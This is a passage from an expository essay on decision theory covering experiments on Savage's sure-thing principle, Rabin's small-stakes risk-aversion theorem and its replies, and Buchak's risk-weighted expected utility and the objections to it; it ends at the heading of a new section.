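The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that behavior is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after seeing it analyzed. By this standard, Savage's first answers were irrational for him. To find out whether the same answers are irrational for other people, experimenters have to show them how the answers conflict with the sure-thing principle and let them choose again.

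MacCrimmon tried this with 38 business executives in 1968. After choosing, they read two prepared answers, one defending each side, and then discussed their choices in an interview. Mongin reports a shift towards independence during the interviews, but the interviewer may have talked people into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) emphasises that the executives corrected violations of transitivity and stochastic dominance much more readily than Allais-type choices.

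Paul Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Each of their 29 participants made Allais's two choices, read an argument against the position they had taken, and chose again. Seventeen of them (59%) chose the Allais pattern. Mongin reports this count for the final round, while the encyclopedia gives it as the rate for the whole study. In either case, Savage's argument did not persuade the group as a whole. In a second experiment, new participants rated the two arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then choose as Savage would have advised.

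MacCrimmon and Larsson found a similar mismatch when they asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten of them had made common-consequence choices that fully agreed with expected utility. On average, these ten still rated a rule of preferring certainty higher than the rules behind the theory, so people can evidently follow the sure-thing principle without accepting it as a reason for their choices.

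People may also repeat an earlier answer because they do not want to think again. Mongin therefore suggests using different problems in the second round and giving most weight to people whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse. V. Eli took this approach in a 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the participants Eli classed as rational, more endorsed a rule favouring certainty than a rule based on expected utility.

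Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first described several axioms as general rules and asked participants, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants were less likely to select the control rules, which had no normative appeal, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they read. Most participants (83%) wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but 75% of those people then violated it when choosing between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed these participants each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave things as they were. Of the inconsistent participants, 34% changed their choices to fit the rule and 16% dropped the rule.

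Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that most violations are mistakes. Their design may favour this result, because people can find a rule more attractive in the abstract than when they see what it requires in a particular case. Slovic and Tversky's participants, by contrast, saw exactly what each argument implied for the gambles in front of them. Still, the participants who revised their choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study had endorsed the rule before anyone confronted them, so it is hard to attribute their revisions to an experimenter's persuasion.

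People who revise a choice to fit the principle give it more weight than their first reaction. That doesn't show that someone who accepts Allais's argument is mistaken, and Dietrich and colleagues stress that Savage's reasoning need not persuade anyone else. Refusing to revise doesn't always count against the principle either. About half of Nielsen and Rehbeck's inconsistent participants kept both their choices and the rule, so by their own account they still wanted to follow a principle that their choices violated.

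## Can concave utility explain caution over small sums?

Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. A single refusal breaks none of Savage's postulates, because some concave utility function will always fit it. But a smooth utility function is normally almost straight over a range of $210, so it must bend very sharply to produce the refusal. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if an agent has a concave utility function for its total wealth and refuses this bet however rich it is, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

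### Why small risks hardly matter

Under Pratt's approximation, the risk premium π for a small gamble is

π ≈ ½σ²r(w),

where σ² is the gamble's variance, w is the agent's wealth and r(w) is the curvature ratio −u″(w)/u′(w), which economists call the *Arrow–Pratt measure* of absolute risk aversion. The formula comes from comparing two costs. Paying π to avoid a gamble with an average payoff of zero costs the agent about πu′(w) in utility, while accepting the gamble costs it about −½σ²u″(w). The premium makes the two equal.

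If all the stakes shrink to a tenth, the variance and the risk premium shrink to a hundredth, but the average gain from a favourable bet shrinks only to a tenth. An agent with a smooth utility function will therefore accept any bet with a positive average gain if the stakes are small enough.

Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and $100,000, so that r(w) is 1/100,000:

| Even chance of | Average gain | Risk premium | Choice |
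|---|---|---|---|
| losing $100 or gaining $110 | $5 | $0.06 | accept |
| losing $1,000 or gaining $1,100 | $50 | $5.51 | accept |
| losing $10,000 or gaining $11,000 | $500 | $550 | refuse |

The logarithmic agent would refuse the first bet only if it had less than $1,100, and an agent with square-root utility only if it had less than about $551. An agent with $100,000 would need an Arrow–Pratt measure of about 0.0009 to refuse it, roughly ninety times the logarithmic agent's measure at the same wealth.

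A utility function with a kink is an exception. At the kink, the premium shrinks in proportion to the stakes rather than to their square, so the agent can refuse a favourable bet however small it is. But a concave function can't have a kink at every level of wealth, so a kink doesn't explain why an agent would refuse the bet at any level of wealth.

### Rabin's theorem

Suppose an agent has a concave utility function for its total wealth and refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. Let one unit be the utility of the last $100 it owns. One way to prove Rabin's result is as follows:

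1. The agent refuses the bet, so gaining $110 can't be worth more than losing $100. The next $110 therefore adds at most one unit.
2. The agent would still refuse if it were $110 richer. The second $110 is therefore worth no more than the $100 just before it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, where the curve is flatter, so it is worth at most 10/11 of the first $110.
3. The same reasoning applies at each further step. Successive gains of $110 are worth at most 1, 10/11, (10/11)² and so on. This series adds up to 11, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 11 units.
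4. Losses grow in the same way. The last $110 the agent owns is worth at least 1.1 units, because the curve is at least as steep further down. The agent would also refuse the bet if it were $110 poorer, so the next $100 down is worth at least as much as that last $110. The next $110 down is then worth at least 1.1 times as much.
5. Nine such steps cover $990 and cost the agent at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ units, or about 14.9. This is more than 11, so the agent won't risk $1,000 for any prize.

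The refusals thus imply that the value of an extra dollar falls geometrically as the agent gets richer. With $11,100 more, the agent would value an extra dollar less than a ten-thousandth as much as now.

### Is the premise too strong?

Nobody has refused a bet at every possible level of wealth, but Rabin also gave results for limited ranges of wealth. If an agent refuses the $100/$110 bet whenever it has less than $300,000, then when it has $290,000 it must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

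The economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano replied that no reasonable expected-utility maximiser would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. If its caution about large risks is moderate, its Arrow–Pratt measure must fall towards zero as it gets richer, so it will eventually accept the bet. The agent with logarithmic utility starts to accept it at a wealth of $1,100.

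Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, responded by assuming that the agent refuses the $100/$110 bet over a shorter range of wealth levels. If it refuses the bet at its present wealth and at every level up to $20,000 above it, it must refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. It would not pay four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, which is worth $100 on average. If it instead refuses the bet at its present wealth and at every level down to $30,000 below it, it must refuse a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000.

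Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's reply shows that expected-utility maximisers with moderate caution about large risks would accept the small bet, but it doesn't explain why so many people refuse it. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million. 71% of them turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550.

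### Utility of income

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, object that expected utility theory doesn't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. An agent may assign utilities to income, meaning gains and losses relative to its current wealth. If it then refuses the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth, each refusal concerns the same stretch of the utility curve, from −$100 to $110. Refusing at more wealth levels therefore adds no further constraint, and the rest of the curve can have almost any shape.

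Cox and Sadiraj give an example in which the utility of an income of y dollars is √(200 + y) from −$100 to $100 and continues in a straight line on either side. The function is concave, and the agent refuses the $100/$110 bet however rich it is. Yet it would reasonably accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700.

Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge the drawback that such an agent invests the same amount in shares whether it is rich or poor. They therefore also propose a utility function that depends on both wealth and income without adding them together.

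A more serious problem arises when the agent makes two decisions separately. Suppose Cox and Sadiraj's agent first chooses between a sure $300 and an even chance of $200 or $409. It takes the gamble, because its utility is linear over that range and the gamble pays $304.50 on average. It then refuses the $100/$110 bet. This leaves it with an even chance of $200 or $409. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $200 or $410, which stochastically dominates what it got.

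Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that any agent that considers its gambles separately can fall into this trap unless its caution is the same at every level of income. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the conflict with dominance to agents that consider their risks in groups. Constant caution avoids the trap but brings back Rabin's problem, because an agent with constant caution strong enough to refuse the $100/$110 bet won't risk $1,000 for any prize.

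The income reply also fails if the agent is cautious at many levels of *income*. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, consider an agent that prefers a sure x + 100 to an even chance of x or x + 210, for every whole number x from 900 to 50,000. Its utility curve for income must then flatten as fast as the wealth curve did in Rabin's theorem, so it would prefer a sure 3,000 to an even chance of 900 or about a trillion.

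### Experiments on the premise

Cox and colleagues tested such preferences with students in Germany and India, as Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) report in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*. The 41 German students chose between a sure amount and an even chance of getting €100 less or €110 more. A majority preferred the sure amount at all six levels, from €3,000 to €110,000. An arrangement with a casino gave the students a small chance of being paid for real.

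Most of 30 students in India refused to risk 20 rupees to gain 30 at each of six sure amounts from 100 to 6,000 rupees. Most of another 40 refused to risk 50 rupees, about a day's salary, to gain 90. These results count against explaining the caution by concave utility of income, as well as of wealth. However, the theorem requires the same person to refuse at every amount in between, and these majorities do not prove that any one student would have done so.

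In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, 88% of 77 students in Rotterdam refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. The students' other choices implied that their utility for such sums was linear, so curvature did not explain the refusals.

Bleichrodt and colleagues then described the same final payments in two ways, using a chance of winning close to one half:

- The student gets €11, and can then either keep it or take a gamble that loses €10 or gains another €11.
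- The student gets €1, and then chooses between a sure €10 and a gamble that pays €21 or nothing.

Either way, the safe option leaves the student with €11 and the gamble with €1 or €22. Under the first description, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% under the second. A utility function for final wealth can't explain the difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute Rabin's paradox to *loss aversion*, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. They estimated that losses counted about twice as much for these students. Someone who weighed losses this way but otherwise had linear utility would want a possible gain of $200 to risk $100, and $2,000 to risk $1,000, so their caution would not become absurd at higher stakes.

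They also conclude that loss aversion is the only cause, which seems too strong. If 62% still played safe when neither option involved a loss, something else was probably making people cautious too.

### Do other theories do better?

Safra and Segal extended Rabin's argument to a wide class of theories that give up the independence axiom. These theories value lotteries by a smooth rule, which behaves like expected utility when a lottery changes only slightly. Each lottery therefore has its own "local" utility function. If these functions consistently imply more risk aversion, or consistently imply less, as the lotteries improve, refusals of small bets again imply absurd refusals of large ones.

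Decision rules that are not smooth at certainty can allow caution over small sums without implying extreme caution over large ones. Under risk-weighted utility, for example, the agent can give the better outcome of an even bet a weight of less than ½. If that weight is 0.47 and utility is linear, the agent refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, because 0.47 × 110 is less than 0.53 × 100. It still accepts an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $1,130.

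This escape assumes that the agent's wealth is otherwise certain, which is rarely true. Mu and colleagues show that once other risks are large enough, accepting a small favourable bet stochastically dominates refusing it. Suppose that each time we lower a low wealth threshold by λ dollars, the agent's chance of ending up below it falls by a factor of e. Losing $100 multiplies this chance by e^(100/λ), and gaining $110 multiplies it by e^(−110/λ). If the average of these two factors is at most 1, accepting the bet does not raise the chance of ending up below the threshold. This happens once λ reaches about $1,100, and Mu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, accepting the bet then does not raise the chance of ending up below any other level of wealth either.

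Any agent that respects stochastic dominance must accept the $100/$110 bet if its wealth is already risky enough and it takes that risk into account. For one common distribution, a standard deviation of $1,557 is enough. With thinner-tailed risks the threshold is higher, about $10,500 in one example. Someone with $100,000 in an American index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. The result also covers agents that value certainty, since their wealth was already uncertain. People who refuse the bet are therefore probably considering it in isolation.

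### When the agent sets its own probabilities

Rabin's argument assumes that the agent considers winning and losing equally likely, but in Savage's theory, probabilities are the agent's own. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, shows that without the assumption of equal odds, almost nothing follows from a refusal. An agent that refuses the $100/$110 bet must also refuse bets with at least as large a possible loss and no better ratio of gain to loss. It must therefore refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1,100, but it could still accept a risk of $1,000 to win $1,200. It may have refused the first bet only because it thought losing slightly more likely than winning.

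An observer can deal with this by offering the bet on heads and then, separately, on tails. An agent that satisfies Savage's postulates must consider one side at least as likely as the other. If it refuses both bets, it has refused one that it considers at least as likely to win as to lose, and Rabin's argument applies again. Whitmeyer avoids this by letting the utility of money depend on which state occurs, but Savage's theorem gives the agent a single utility function for all states.

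### What follows for P2

Refusing small bets at every level of wealth does not violate P2. An agent whose risk aversion stays the same as its wealth changes could refuse them all, and also refuse to risk $1,000 for a chance at $1 billion. We would find it absurdly timid, but its choices would be consistent and satisfy P2.

A concave utility function for wealth can explain why an agent refuses the small bet, unless the agent refuses it over a wide range of wealth and also accepts very favourable large bets, as most people presumably would. Even then, the agent may satisfy P2 if it assigns utilities to gains and losses rather than to wealth, or if its utility curve bends upwards somewhere outside that range. The pair of choices in the three-event test is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because no utility function for the outcomes in the table can fit both choices.

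Concave utility for wealth is still a reasonable explanation of why people insure their houses, where the possible loss is a large part of what they own, but a poor explanation of why they turn down a $100 bet. Anyone who fits a utility function to such refusals will badly mispredict what the same people do when more is at stake. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that allow for random error, whose predictions from small stakes also go wrong at other stakes.

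## Can it be rational to break the sure-thing principle?

Expected utility theory can represent an agent's risk aversion only through the curvature of the agent's utility function. When no utility function fits the agent's choices, as in the Allais case, defenders of the theory can say that the agent is making a mistake. Others think the theory is at fault, because a sensible agent can care about a gamble's overall distribution of prizes as well as the prizes themselves. According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as a standard of rationality, while the view that Allais's choices are permissible is particularly popular among philosophers. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule lets an agent violate P2 while respecting stochastic dominance and continuity.

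### One curve for two attitudes

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory explains both choices with a concave utility function. That seems right for Alice, but it treats Bob's attitude to risk as if it were an attitude to money.

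People can also mistake the diminishing value of extra goods for an aversion to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who won't swap his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he is risk averse. The gambler answers that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and that a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him.

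Economists usually reply that a utility function only summarises choices, so it need not separate the reasons behind them. Stefánsson and Bradley object that we often want to explain a choice by saying that the option had the highest expected utility for the person choosing. An adviser who recommends an option on the same grounds also needs utilities that exist before the choice is made.

The complaint shows that the usual label is misleading, but not that expected utility theory gives bad advice. The theory permits all of Bob's choices as long as a single concave utility function fits them. The dispute about rationality begins when Bob's liking for a secure minimum leads him to choices that no utility function fits.

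### Weighting improvements by rank

One can calculate expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 9 or 25 paperclips guarantees the paperclip agent a utility of 3 and gives it a half chance of 2 more, so its expected utility is 3 + ½ × 2 = 4. Buchak replaces the ½ with r(½), where r is the agent's *risk function*, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight never falls as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 3 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5, and its certainty equivalent drops from 16 paperclips to 12.25.

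With more than two outcomes, the agent takes the improvements one step at a time. Let the outcomes from worst to best be x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU) of the gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, like p², the agent is cautious, because an extra percentage point of probability counts for more when the outcome is already likely. Bob could have linear utility for money and the risk function r(p) = p², and the coin toss for $100 would then be worth $25 to him.

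The economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". Economists call this kind of rule *rank-dependent* because an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking as well as on its probability. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that Quiggin meant the formula to describe choices, whereas Buchak uses it to say which choices are rational. Quiggin also took the probabilities as given, while Buchak's agent, like Savage's, has its own subjective probabilities.

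If r is strictly increasing, a better chance of a better outcome always makes a gamble more valuable, so the agent respects stochastic dominance. If r is also continuous, a tiny change in probability changes the gamble's value only slightly, as P6 requires. The agent values certainty because it completes a guarantee, and values a near-guarantee almost as much, so this view avoids the problem that arises when certainty carries a bonus of its own.

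### The Allais choices again

Buchak uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million for the Allais gambles, which keeps the ratio in Savage's version. Suppose that an agent's utility is the square root of the number of millions and that r(p) = p²:

| Gamble | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 2: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (√5 − 1) | about 0.992 |
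| 3: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.1² × √5 | about 0.0224 |

The agent picks Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais predicted. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would pick Gambles 2 and 4, since Gamble 2 has an expected utility of about 1.11. The choices differ because, under the risk function, the effect of adding one percentage point depends on the starting probability. Raising the chance of getting at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight of that improvement, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

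The agent still needs concave utility to make both Allais choices. With this risk function, it makes them only if $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million, if getting nothing has a utility of zero. If its utility were linear in money, it would take Gamble 2.

### The part of P2 that survives

The three-event test shows which part of P2 this agent gives up. With the probabilities used earlier, the agent passes, because it is cautious enough to take the safe act both times. Its violation appears if the three events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The safe act pays 16 paperclips on the second and third events. The risky act pays 9 on the second and 25 on the third. Both pay the same on the first event, and the table varies that shared payment:

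| Shared payment on the first event | REU of the safe act | REU of the risky act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.07 | risky |
| 16 | 4.00 | 3.97 | safe |
| 100 | 5.50 | 5.87 | risky |

P2 requires the same choice in every row. Buchak's agent obeys a restricted version, in which the shared outcome must not matter as long as the states have the same order, from worst to best, under all the acts involved. Such acts are called *comonotonic*. When the shared payment is 9 or less, the first event is the worst case under both acts, and the agent always prefers the risky act by the same margin. When the payment is 25 or more, the first event is the best case under both, and the margin is again constant. Changing the payment can therefore affect the choice only if it varies between 9 and 25 or moves from one range to another.

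Buchak explains the restriction through trade-offs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the two bets in each of the first three rows below:

| Bet A (heads, tails) | Bet B (heads, tails) |
|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 |
| $10, $50 | $0, $70 |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 |

In each row, bet A pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. Under expected utility, indifference in the first three rows implies indifference in the fourth. But an agent with linear utility who gives the better side of the coin a weight of ⅓ is indifferent in the first three rows and values A at $70 and B at $80 in the fourth. The extra $10 goes to the worse side of the bet in the first three rows and to the better side in the fourth. Buchak compares this with taking $20 from the best-off person in a group to give $10 to the worst-off, which someone might approve of without approving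 of the reverse.

Buchak adds a further axiom to rule out the possibility that the agent is just a pessimist who thinks the worse outcome is always more likely. If the agent would rather have the better of two outcomes on one event than on another, it must keep that preference whatever the two outcomes are and whatever the act yields outside those events. Its probabilities therefore don't change with the stakes. She proves that preferences satisfying all her axioms, including P6, determine a single risk function as well as the probabilities and utilities that Savage's theorem provides.

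### Why care about the whole gamble?

Buchak regards decision theory as an account of how to take effective means to one's ends. An agent has to judge how much it wants each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it. She argues that when one act guarantees something fairly good and another might lead to something much better, the agent must also decide how much a secure minimum matters compared with a chance of more. Expected utility theory requires everyone to take the average. Buchak thinks rational agents may differ here, just as they may differ in what they want, and that anyone who insists on the average needs to justify it.

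This shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show where rational caution ends. Easwaran allows the risk weights to be infinite, so that an agent can put the worst outcome ahead of everything else and still respect stochastic dominance. Such an agent prefers a gamble on 9 or 25 paperclips to a sure 9, whereas an agent that looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent. But Easwaran's agent would also choose a sure 9 over a gamble on a million if the gamble carried any chance, however small, of yielding 8. That violates P6. Easwaran argues that the rule still preserves Buchak's picture of means and ends, since every possible improvement counts in an act's favour. Ruling out such extreme caution therefore requires continuity as a separate condition. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree that expected utility is too restrictive, but they also reject Buchak's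 theory.

### Can events that exclude each other interact?

The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence in 1952 with an argument close to Savage's own. Two goods, like tea and sugar, can make each other more valuable when you have both. But a coin toss can't give both heads and tails, so the prize you would have got on tails can't affect the value of the prize you get on heads. Your preference between prizes on heads should therefore not depend on the prize on tails.

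Buchak can accept that the prizes do not affect each other, since in her theory 16 paperclips have the same utility in every gamble. But how much a prize contributes to the value of an act can vary, because it depends on the act's other possible outcomes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak says that outcomes and whole acts have fixed values, but that a part of an act has no fixed value apart from the rest. Assuming that it must have one amounts to assuming most of P2.

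Samuelson's argument therefore doesn't prove P2, but it raises a difficulty. Once the coin has landed, the other prize is unavailable, and an agent that cared about the whole gamble may no longer want what it had planned to choose. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that this can leave such an agent worse off by its own standards. Whether it does depends on how the agent makes a series of choices.

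### Are values estimates?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that an act's value should be an estimate of the utility it will actually produce. His blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that if an agent violates expected utility theory, its preferences do not match its estimates of what the acts are worth.

Buchak illustrates Pettigrew's argument with a fair coin. A bet on either side is worth 100 units of utility if it wins and nothing if it loses, and declining to bet is worth 50. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. If error is the squared distance between the estimate and the result, the first agent's total error is 50² + 50² = 5,000 and the second agent's is 75² + 25² = 6,250. Pettigrew proves that,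 for any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth in every state.

The second agent doesn't choose a worse act as a result, since it declines to bet and gets 50. Buchak replies that the agent also has no reason to count all errors equally, because it cares more about being right when things go badly. More fundamentally, she thinks a ranking of means to an end need not be a set of forecasts. She concedes that her agent cannot be trying to estimate values accurately in the ordinary sense. The comparison also depends on how error is measured. An average is the estimate that minimises expected squared error, so squaring favours expected utility from the start. If we added up the distances instead, the two agents would tie at 100.

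### Is the theory harder to use?

Briggs also objects that Buchak's theory makes decisions harder to simplify. Suppose you might buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unpleasant additive. The utility of buying it is between −50 and −30 if it is cursed, and between 10 and 30 if it isn't. An expected-utility maximiser can replace the cursed cases with their average, do the same for the others, and compare the results. In Briggs's view, Buchak's agent can't, because the value of each part depends on the rest.

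Buchak shows that this is only partly true. Her agent can consider a group of cases separately if no case outside the group falls between them in the ranking. The cursed cases meet this condition because each is worse than every uncursed case. The cases with a topping do not, because some cases without one fall between them. The agent loses a useful shortcut, but it can still start with the most important question, whether the yogurt is cursed.

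### Do people choose this way for Buchak's reasons?

The philosopher James Joyce argues that we don't need a new theory of rationality to explain the Allais choices. He attributes them to loss aversion and to people's habit of treating a certain $1 million as already theirs, both of which he considers irrational.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that some people choose this way, and cites a small experiment by Oliver (2003) with health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of the 38 participants made Allais-type choices, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fitted Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fitted Joyce's, and three mixed the two. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common. Even if Joyce is right about most people, that wouldn't show that choosing for Buchak's reasons is irrational.

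### Is a certain million really certain?

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory has trouble accounting for the choices that made it attractive. Money matters for what it does for your life, which could still go well or badly with $1 million, so even the "certain" million is a gamble. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore this and use the average utility of life with $1 million. Buchak's agent can't, because grouping outcomes changes how the risk is spread. With the risk function r(p) = p², equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 are worth 5/9. If we first replace the two worst outcomes with the value of an even gamble between them, which is ¼, the same prospect is worth only 4/9.

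The theory therefore has to apply to complete outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg rebuilt the Allais gambles this way, giving $0, $1 million and $5 million average utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and spreading the possible outcomes around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², Gamble 1 is then worth about 0.887 and Gamble 2 about 0.900, so the agent prefers Gamble 2. It still prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, so it now chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would.

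Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions from p to p¹⁰ and found that none, however cautious, produced the Allais pattern at this spread. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and almost 2.9 produced it. But that spread implies near-total certainty that life with the $1 million will turn out better than you would have expected without it. Even p² is very cautious, since an agent with that risk function and linear utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

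Buchak first replies by questioning the bell curves. A million dollars makes most disasters much less likely, so life with it should have a high typical value and a long tail of bad outcomes, while life without it should have a long tail of good ones. With curves like these and a smaller difference in utility between the two prizes, r(p) = p² produces the Allais pattern at spreads of up to 0.17. She also replies that a thought experiment asks people to take its prizes at face value. If they treat $1 million as a final outcome, their reasoning is sound, and the theory explains why. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

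The second reply defends the consistency of Allais's reasoning, but it makes the theory less useful as a guide to everyday caution, because hardly any real option is certain once we count the rest of the agent's life. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues also made this point about small bets.

### Putting regret into the outcomes

Some defenders of expected utility accept both Allais choices but describe the outcomes differently, an approach Stefánsson attributes to Paul Weirich and John Broome. Drawing ticket 1 leaves you with nothing in both Gamble 2 and Gamble 4, but in Gamble 2 you turned down a certain fortune, while in Gamble 4 you would probably have got nothing anyway. If getting nothing is worse in Gamble 2, the two choices differ in more than the payment that each pair of gambles shares, so P2 doesn't require them to match.

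If one unit is the difference in utility between nothing and $1 million, an agent with square-root utility values Gamble 2 about 0.114 units above the sure $1 million before we count any regret. Only one ticket in a hundred brings regret, so regret would have to lower utility by more than 11 units to reverse the preference, which is hard to believe. For someone who thinks $5 million is only 1.2 times as good as $1 million, any loss above one unit would be enough. Regret can therefore explain the choices of people who care little about the larger prize, but it is a poor explanation for the square-root agent.

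The explanation also depends on whether the feeling is regret or disappointment. Regret, in a narrow sense, compares what you got with what you would have got from the other option. If everyone sees the winning ticket, someone who chose Gamble 4 and drew ticket 1 learns that Gamble 3 would have won. The regret is then the same in both choices, and P2 applies again. Disappointment compares what you got with what your own gamble might have paid, so it would still be worse after Gamble 2 than after Gamble 4. Someone who attributes the Allais pattern to regret should therefore expect the pattern to disappear when people know they will see the ticket.

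Unlimited redescription would make P2 empty. If the description of every outcome includes the act that produced it, no two acts share an outcome, and nobody can violate P2. Pettigrew proposed a redescription of this kind to show that Buchak's agent maximises expected utility. He multiplies the utility of each outcome by its risk weight and divides by its probability. For an even chance of 9 or 25 paperclips, with r(p) = p², this turns utilities of 3 and 5 into 4.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3.5, which equals the gamble's REU.

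Buchak objects that the new numbers don't measure anything recognisable. In this example, the worse outcome gets the higher number. Yet if we first subtract 3 from every utility, which should make no difference, the new numbers are 0 and 1, and the better outcome gets the higher one. More generally, she argues that defenders of expected utility face a dilemma. If they may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, almost any utilities and probabilities will fit an agent's choices, but if there are limits, no utilities and probabilities will fit some reasonable preferences.

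Broome's answer is to distinguish two outcomes only when it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This gives P2 some content again, but people must agree on what is worth caring about before they can apply it. Allais and Savage could both accept P2 on these terms and still disagree about whether getting nothing is worse when you could have had a certain million. Redescription also fits awkwardly into Savage's theory, which requires the agent to rank acts that give the same outcome in every state. No act could give you "nothing, after turning down a certain million" in every state, since that outcome is bad partly because you might have won.

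An agent that cares only about paperclips can't use this defence. It doesn't care about avoiding regret, so if it picks b and a* in the three-event test, it has violated P2.

### Utilities over chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that caution is not an attitude to prizes, but they reject her claim that it is neither a belief nor a desire. They argue that when Bob turns down bets and hedges the ones he has, he is trying to make the world a certain way, as people do when they act on a desire. They conclude that his caution is a desire to have his chances arranged one way rather than another.

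They therefore give the agent utilities for chances as well as for goods, building on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents can value any proposition about the world. Bob may value money linearly but value a half chance of $100 at less than $50. Alice values chances in proportion to their size but gets little from the second $50. The theory describes both people correctly without a separate risk function.

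Stefánsson and Bradley show that valuing lotteries by their expected utility amounts to *chance neutrality*, which means that once you know whether something happened, you don't care what its chance was. Someone who reasons as Allais did violates chance neutrality if they consider getting nothing worse after a 99% chance of a fortune than after a 10% chance. Stefánsson and Bradley think chance neutrality is a claim about what is worth wanting, so an agent can reject it without being inconsistent.

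Their theory also covers a kind of caution that Buchak's does not. Most people would rather bet on heads with a fair coin than with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when they don't know which, even though they think heads is equally likely in both cases. Buchak's formula gives the two bets the same value. In their theory, a half chance of winning can be worth 0.6 on a scale where no chance is worth 0 and certain victory is worth 1. The bet on the fair coin is then worth 0.6, because it gives you a half chance for sure. The other bet gives you either no chance or certain victory, so it is worth the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

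This makes P2 empty for gambles with known chances, because the agent can value each lottery as a thing in its own right. The theory doesn't restrict how the value of a chance grows with its size, so choosing both b and a* need not be inconsistent. But an agent that doesn't know the chances still has to average over the possibilities, as with the second coin. Suppose someone has already settled which of the three events occurs and sealed the result in an envelope. Each event now has a chance of 0 or 1. If the agent cares only about paperclips and its present chances of getting them, it must value each act at an average over the three events, and P2 again forbids choosing both b and a*. An agent that also cared about what the chances used to be could avoid the conflict, but only by including those past chances in its outcomes.

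## Does an agent that breaks the principle lose by it?

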